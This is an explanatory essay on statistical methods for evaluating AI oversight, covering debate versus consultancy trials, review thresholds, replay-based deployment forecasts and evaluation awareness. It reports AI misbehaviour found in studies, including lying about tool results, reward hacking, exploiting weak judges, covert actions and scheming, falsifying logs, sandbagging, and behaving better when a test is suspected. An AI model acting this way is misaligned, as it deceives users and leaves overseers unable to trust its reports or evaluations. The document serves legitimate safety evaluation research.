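*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple forms of help let people judge an AI's answers better when they know it is usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after talking to a model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group's final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

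Each participant in that study got one question on each of four topics, and the model was right on exactly three of the four, but participants saw different questions from a pool of 192. Regressions that included effects for each person and question sometimes failed to converge. Simpler regressions, which treat the answers as independent, showed no significant improvement in accuracy (p = 0.43). In an exploratory analysis, however, the opposing arguments helped when the model was wrong.

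In the second study, all 106 participants answered the same 48 questions, saw GPT-4's answer to each, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. That group scored 73%, and the other scored 74% (p = 0.19). The spread of individual scores implies an interval of roughly −3 to +1 percentage points for the list's effect, so a large benefit on these questions is unlikely. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

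The main test compared people's total scores, which allows for variation between people but treats the 48 questions as fixed. Recchia and colleagues also measured how much each person's log-odds for the correct answer rose during a question, and here the result depended on which variation the test allowed for. The rise was 1.00 with the list and 1.17 without it. Comparing people's averages gave p = 0.09, while a regression on single answers gave p = 0.010 for nearly the same difference. The regression allowed each person and question a separate starting level but assumed that everyone in a group improved by the same amount. If people improve by different amounts, the regression's standard error is too small, so p = 0.09 is the safer result.

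Comparisons between debate and a single adviser (consultancy) have been more favourable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge 121 claims about COVID-19, in 448 sessions per method. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. First guesses were slightly better in the debate sessions (63.2% against 61.4%), so the difference in improvement is about 8 points. Both methods used the same claims, but the regressions don't use this matching because they include an effect for each person and none for each claim. The published averages imply that about 51 of the 68 people took part in both kinds of session, so carry-over between methods is possible.

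The size of debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the adviser is wrong. According to the published counts, people reached the right verdict in 84% of sessions when the adviser was correct and 37% when the adviser was wrong. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat a modern frontier model that chose its own side.

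Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided carry-over between sessions by giving each person only one. People answered a question about a technology such as nuclear fusion, read a debate or consulted an adviser, and answered the same question again. The pairing is therefore within a person:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
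|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| **Consultancy** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

McNemar's test gives p = 0.028 for the debate group's improvement, after correction for multiple comparisons. The consultancy group did not improve, but comparing the methods requires testing the difference between the groups. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, with a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so more of its members had a wrong answer to correct. Debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and turned 11% of right answers wrong. At those rates, a group that started at the consultancy group's accuracy would finish at 63%, about 14 points above the consultancy group. The evidence favours debate, but less decisively than the p-value for one group suggests.

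The quality of the arguments may affect how oversight methods compare. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a person (p = 0.04). With AI systems in those roles, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The paper attributes the accuracy of AI consultancy partly to the AI being poor at arguing for wrong answers. The p-value comes from a test of two proportions, which does not account for shared judges or questions.

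### AI judges and equal false-alarm rates

With AI judges, the evaluator can return to the ordinary paired design and even show the same transcript to several judges. Rahman and colleagues replayed the human sessions to GPT-4o. Its accuracy on debates was almost the same as people's (69.8% against 70.1%), but it gave the same verdict as the human judges only 67.9% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, by contrast, generated a new transcript for every judge in its human trial, so disagreements between those judges may partly reflect differences between the transcripts.

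An experiment with one AI judge has J = 1, no matter how many items it uses. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Among the other AI judges that they tested without telling them beforehand what to believe, the change in accuracy from reading a debate ranged from +5.6 points for GPT-5.2 to −24.8 points for the small model Gemma 3 4B.

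When the overseer's job is to flag bad transcripts, accuracy alone can mislead, because a method can catch more simply by flagging more. Suppose an evaluator runs two review methods on the same 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful transcripts:

| | Harmless transcripts flagged | Harmful transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Critique, original cut-off** | 10% | 80% |
| **Critique, stricter cut-off** | 3% | 60% |
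| **Debate** | 3% | 65% |

Critique looks better at its original cut-off, but it also raises more than three times as many false alarms. If each method gives a suspicion score, the evaluator can move the cut-offs until both flag the same share of harmless transcripts. At a 3% false-alarm rate, debate catches 130 harmful transcripts and critique catches 120. Both methods judge the same 200 transcripts, so the evaluator can use a paired test. If debate alone catches 25 and critique alone catches 15, McNemar's test gives p = 0.11, and the comparison is inconclusive.

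The false-alarm rate should be based on how many flagged transcripts people have time to review. The ranking of the methods can change with this rate, since debate might catch only 75% of harmful transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The cut-offs are estimates based on few transcripts, since 3% of 1,000 is only 30. A bootstrap should account for this by resampling the harmless and harmful transcripts separately and resetting both cut-offs each time.

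### When oversight changes the transcripts

This comparison assumes that the transcripts would be the same under either method. That assumption fails once the verdicts are used to train the model. Suppose 80% of a model's harmful transcripts contain crude errors and 20% contain subtle ones. Critique catches every crude error and no subtle ones, while debate catches 65% of each. On fixed transcripts, critique's catch rate is 15 points higher. But a model trained against critique is penalized only for crude errors, so it may learn to make subtle ones instead, and critique would then catch none of its errors.

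*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* argues that a method meant for training also needs to be tested for how much it amplifies existing mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that shows this concern is real. Training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, training with debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) compared with ordinary AI feedback.

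To compare oversight methods as training signals, a developer has to train separate models with each method, over several runs, and test them all on the same new prompts. The developer must score the responses with a check that neither method used during training, because a model that has learned to exploit its overseer's mistakes will look well behaved to that overseer.

### Review triggered by risk

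Many systems send only suspicious items to a reviewer, which biases a simple comparison of reviewed items with the rest. Suppose a tool marks 1,000 of 10,000 items as risky, and only those are reviewed. Without review, 30% of the risky items and 2% of the others would end in an error. Review halves the error rate on the risky items to 15%. Because the logs show error rates of 15% for reviewed items and 2% for unreviewed ones, review seems to add 13 percentage points, when it actually removes 15 from the rate for the reviewed items. The risk score affects both whether an item is reviewed and how likely it is to end in an error, which creates a back-door path between review and errors.

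Random assignment removes that path. If the developer reviews a random half of the risky items, it compares 15% with 30% on items that differ only by chance. If leaving risky items unreviewed would be too dangerous, the developer can randomly assign them to two kinds of review. This measures which kind is better, but not how much either improves on no review. Neither experiment measures the effect on low-risk items, so a random sample of those needs review as well.

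Such trials are rare even where the stakes are high. According to *Man and machine* (2026), research on AI risk assessments in courts includes only one randomized field trial to date, and the rest consists of laboratory and observational studies. In that trial, as Wang and Baiocchi describe it, a judge made pretrial release decisions and received algorithmic advice in randomly chosen cases. A test for carry-over between cases found none, but it may have been too weak to detect any.

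The developer can also randomize the whole system by switching review on for a random half of all items. If the risk tool keeps running silently on the other half, as Wang and Baiocchi suggest for hidden recommendations, the developer can see which of those items would have triggered a review. In the example, error rates over all items would be 3.3% with the system on and 4.8% with it off, a difference of 3.8 standard errors. Among only the items that the tool marked, they would be 15% and 30%, a difference of 5.8 standard errors. Comparing only the marked items is fair because the tool scored them before any review took place.

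## Does an effect measured on fixed prompts carry over to real use?

An evaluator can always give two models the same first message, but the conversations diverge once the user responds to what each model wrote. The same happens with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or a code editor. If one agent deletes a file early on and the other keeps it, they face different situations from then on.

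### Replay and free running

Evaluators can compare models beyond the first response in two ways. They can *replay* recorded conversations by cutting each one off after a user's message and having both models write the next response. Or they can let conversations *run freely*, giving each model the same first message and letting it continue its own conversation with a person or a simulated user.

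Suppose a user makes a false claim and then presses the point. The old model agrees in its first response half of the time, and the new model a fifth of the time. The evaluator counts how often the second response repeats the falsehood, which depends on what the model said before:

| Second response repeats the falsehood | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **After agreeing at first** | 60% | 50% |
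| **After disagreeing at first** | 10% | 5% |

If the conversations run freely, the old model's rate is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10, or 35%, and the new model's is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14%. The intervention lowers the rate by 21 points. If the evaluator replays the old model's conversations instead, half of the openings the new model continues contain an agreement, so its rate is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 5, or 27.5%, and the measured fall is only 7.5 points.

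The replay measures how the intervention changes the next response to a given history. Free running also includes the other 13.5 points, which arise because the new model agrees less often in the first place. *When Both Sides Adapt* divides the effect of a new model into a performance effect and a composition effect in the same way. The replay result also depends on which model's conversations the evaluator uses. With openings from the new model's conversations, the fall would be 6 points.

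Free running, in which each model holds its own conversation, is closer to what users will experience, but it requires real or simulated users. Simulated users may not behave like people, and randomness in their wording adds noise. Pairing also helps less, because the two conversations share only their first message and usually diverge after it. A replay keeps everything identical up to the scored response, but the new model then has to continue a conversation that contains another model's words.

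In free-running tests, the evaluator should usually score whole conversations. If the old model's conversations last ten turns and the new model's last two, with one bad response in each conversation, the rate per response rises from 10% to 50%, even though a user sees one bad response per conversation with either model. The bootstrap should likewise resample first messages, keeping each with the full conversations that followed from it in both arms.

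Agents also need to start from the same state, so each arm gets its own copy of the files and databases. Replaying an agent's work from the middle is harder, because the evaluator has to restore everything as it was then, including websites and other systems that may have changed since.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method in its safety reviews. It works as follows:

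1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader model mark the responses for each tracked behaviour. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real responses and compare the rates.

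The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study left out business customers, the coding product Codex and conversations with attachments. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

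The study compared replay with OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, test sets made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The test sets cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

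That gap is not conclusive evidence that replay predicts better. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0% and the test therefore predicted no change. On the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Across all 13 cases, there were five where only replay was right and none where only Challenging Prompts was right, which gives p = 0.06 on an exact McNemar test. Even that p-value assumes independent cases, but several share a release or a behaviour. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

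Besides being subject to regression to the mean, Challenging Prompts are far harder than ordinary messages, so results on them measure something different from safety in real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on Challenging Prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in real use. Both results can be correct, since a model may handle ordinary requests better and difficult ones worse.

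### Forecasting the rates

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance. They improved the method after GPT-5.4's release but finalized the revised forecasts before looking at the real outcomes.

The first hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply assuming that they would equal GPT-5.2's. The results did not support it. Replay was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, and common behaviours influence it most. These are five of the behaviours, per 100,000 responses:

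| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Harassment** | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| **Hate** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its prediction for fabricated facts was far too low. These two behaviours almost cancel out in the overall score, and calculator hacking accounts for most of replay's remaining deficit.

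Replay came closer to the new rate than the old rate did on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much, and the old rate is bound to be wrong by at least that factor on the ones that do.

The second hypothesis was that replay would outperform rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. It did so on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, replay did better on eight of the nine behaviours (p = 0.006).

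The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of responses, and the search of real conversations found none. The result depends on how sensitive the search is, and the only evidence on that comes from calculator hacking, where a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it in a replay before that release.

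### Errors from the environment and from older openings

For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Such an error could arise because the openings came from older conversations, or because the environment in which the model wrote its responses differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations, collected after the release:

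real rate / forecast = environment error × opening error

environment error = real rate / replayed rate on GPT-5.4's own openings

opening error = replayed rate on GPT-5.4's own openings / replayed rate on GPT-5.2's openings

The environment error is the difference in results when the same model is given the same kind of openings in different environments. The opening error is the difference between two replays in the same environment whose openings come from different sources. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

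For the worst forecasts, the environment mattered more. Without environment error, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the real product, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also involves a tool, and tools are a more lasting difficulty because their results depend on things outside the conversation.

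Using older openings may have mattered less because they were only a few months old. But the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. More recent openings might therefore improve the forecasts.

Errors in the replay environment distort a comparison between two models less than a forecast of one model's rate. If the environment halves a behaviour in both arms, the ratio between them stays correct. In the replay, hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In real use it rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the replay showed the right direction but underestimated both rates. The errors no longer cancel if the intervention changes how a model uses the tools that the environment reproduces badly.

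For agents, one solution is to have a language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A second model then saw a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these aids, the second model chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though a stronger model might still tell the records apart.

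Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the openings of conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. They found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the rate in real use. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The errors were much larger, by about 37 times, for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work than for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where those behaviours could arise.

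All these replays regenerate only one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This may not hold for an intervention that changes the course of a conversation, as in the example of the false claim, where replay missed nearly two thirds of the effect. Replay also doesn't help much with very rare failures, because one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

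### Test awareness

Realistic openings also matter because models often recognise tests. Suppose the old and new models both misbehave 20% of the time when they don't suspect a test and 2% of the time when they do. The old model suspects a test on 10% of the evaluator's prompts, and training has raised this to 60% in the new model. The measured rates are

old: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2%

new: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2%

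The test shows a 9-point fall in misbehavior. In real use, where neither model suspects a test, both misbehave 20% of the time, so the intervention has no effect.

Identical prompts do not prevent this. Pairing removes bias that arises when the arms face different prompts, as when a router chooses the model. Here the prompts are the same and the training really does change behaviour on them, by this route:

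training → test awareness → behaviour

The 9-point fall is therefore a correct estimate for prompts that look like tests. The mistake would be to expect it elsewhere.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different prompts are. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it was a test, and a monitor checked whether the model's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test:

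| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| **Real conversations** | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| **Replayed conversations** | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| **Tests for scheming** | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| **Tests for reward hacking** | 100% | 1.2% |

Replay brought both measures close to their values in real use. The first column shows only that a model can recognise these tests when asked. The model being tested may not have been considering whether it was in a test.

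### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to scheme. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. As a measurable proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained models to read rules against deception and reason about them before acting, then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

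These were the results, with the figures for stated awareness from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025):

| | Covert actions | Reasoning mentions being tested |
|---|---|---|
| **o3 before training** | 13% | 2.3% |
| **o3 after training** | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| **o4-mini before training** | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| **o4-mini after training** | 0.3% | 5.5% |

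To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being tested and less common when they added such statements. These statements therefore influence what o3 does, but the edits do not show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from awareness.

After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of responses. Even if all of those responses would otherwise have been covert, stated awareness would explain only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop in covert responses, assuming that both averages cover the same responses. The rest must come from better behaviour or from awareness that o3 did not state.

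A test on conversations representative of real use showed a smaller improvement, with deception falling from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI names test awareness as one possible reason. But this test measured a different behaviour by a different method, so the smaller improvement could have other causes.

Training can increase a model's awareness of being tested even when it doesn't target scheming. Apollo Research reports that stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during a training run aimed only at capabilities. Such a change could affect any comparison between an earlier and a later model.

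### Later evidence on test awareness

Later work confirms that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour, but not always for the better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, describes an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. By contrast, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it infers that nothing real is at stake. The test's apparent purpose seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety.

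In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed o3 from late in its capability training to its release. They counted *metagaming*, a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight that comes from outside the scenario. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

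The size of the bias is hard to estimate because prompts that look like tests are often ones that models refuse anyway. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) therefore compares aware and unaware responses to the same prompt, using eight samples per prompt. The difference in refusals varied widely over training. The paper also cites a study by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3 to 6% of responses stated awareness, and the refusal rate on harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher among those responses. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (0.06 × 18).

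However, stated awareness of being tested may be a poor guide to total awareness. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in test-like contexts. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the gap in the style's use between contexts was still 7 points in one model and 65 in another. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared stated awareness with the scores of a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, but its scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test.

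Outside evaluators may see even less, because some companies show only summaries of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

Some studies exclude responses that mention a test and check whether the result still holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) still found its main difference after this exclusion, but warns of selection effects. In a comparison of two arms, excluding these responses has the same flaw as excluding refusals, because the intervention can change which responses remain.

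A better check is to give both arms every prompt twice, with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. If the intervention lowers misbehaviour by nine points with the sentence and two without it, most of the benefit depends on that sentence. The check is incomplete because a prompt without the sentence may still look like a test. Replaying real conversations addresses that problem more directly.

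### Test prompts in one arm's training data

A same-prompt comparison can also mislead if one model was trained on some of the prompts. Suppose the new model was trained on 100 of the 500 prompts in the running example and learned to avoid the behaviour on all of them. Its 75 bad responses then all fall on the other 400 prompts, a rate of 18.75%. If the old model's rate is 21% on both groups, the intervention lowers the rate by only 2.25 percentage points on the 400 unseen prompts, compared with six points on the full set.

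Researchers should therefore check the training data of every arm for overlap with the test prompts. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, compared its test prompts with the data used for its own method and for two alternatives. It found no exact overlap, though one dataset covered the same topics as the attacks in the test. Researchers should also look for reworded prompts, because a model can learn from those too.

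Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of leakage by what closes each one:

| Kind | What reaches the model | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The test item, in any wording | Keeping the test private |
| **Derivative** | The source behind the item | Controlling the sources |
| **Temporal** | The event that settled the answer | Asking about unsettled events |
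| **Distributional** | The pattern that the items follow | Varying or regenerating the items |
| **Acquired** | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the model and reviewing its actions |

Keeping a test private prevents a model from training on the test prompts themselves, but not on similar ones. Such distributional leakage is a particular risk for alignment training, which may use many examples built like the test prompts. The model can then learn to behave well only on prompts that follow that pattern.

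To detect this, an evaluator can give both arms new prompts that test the same behaviour in a different form. If the rate falls by six points on the original prompts and two on the new ones, familiarity may account for the other four. With 500 prompts of each kind and a standard error of 1.5 points for each effect, the four-point gap has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so even this result would be inconclusive.

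Replayed conversations may also leak into training data. OpenAI's simulation used conversations from people who had allowed the company to improve its models with their data, so a later model could have trained on the same openings. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using conversations that took place after the company collected the training data for both models.
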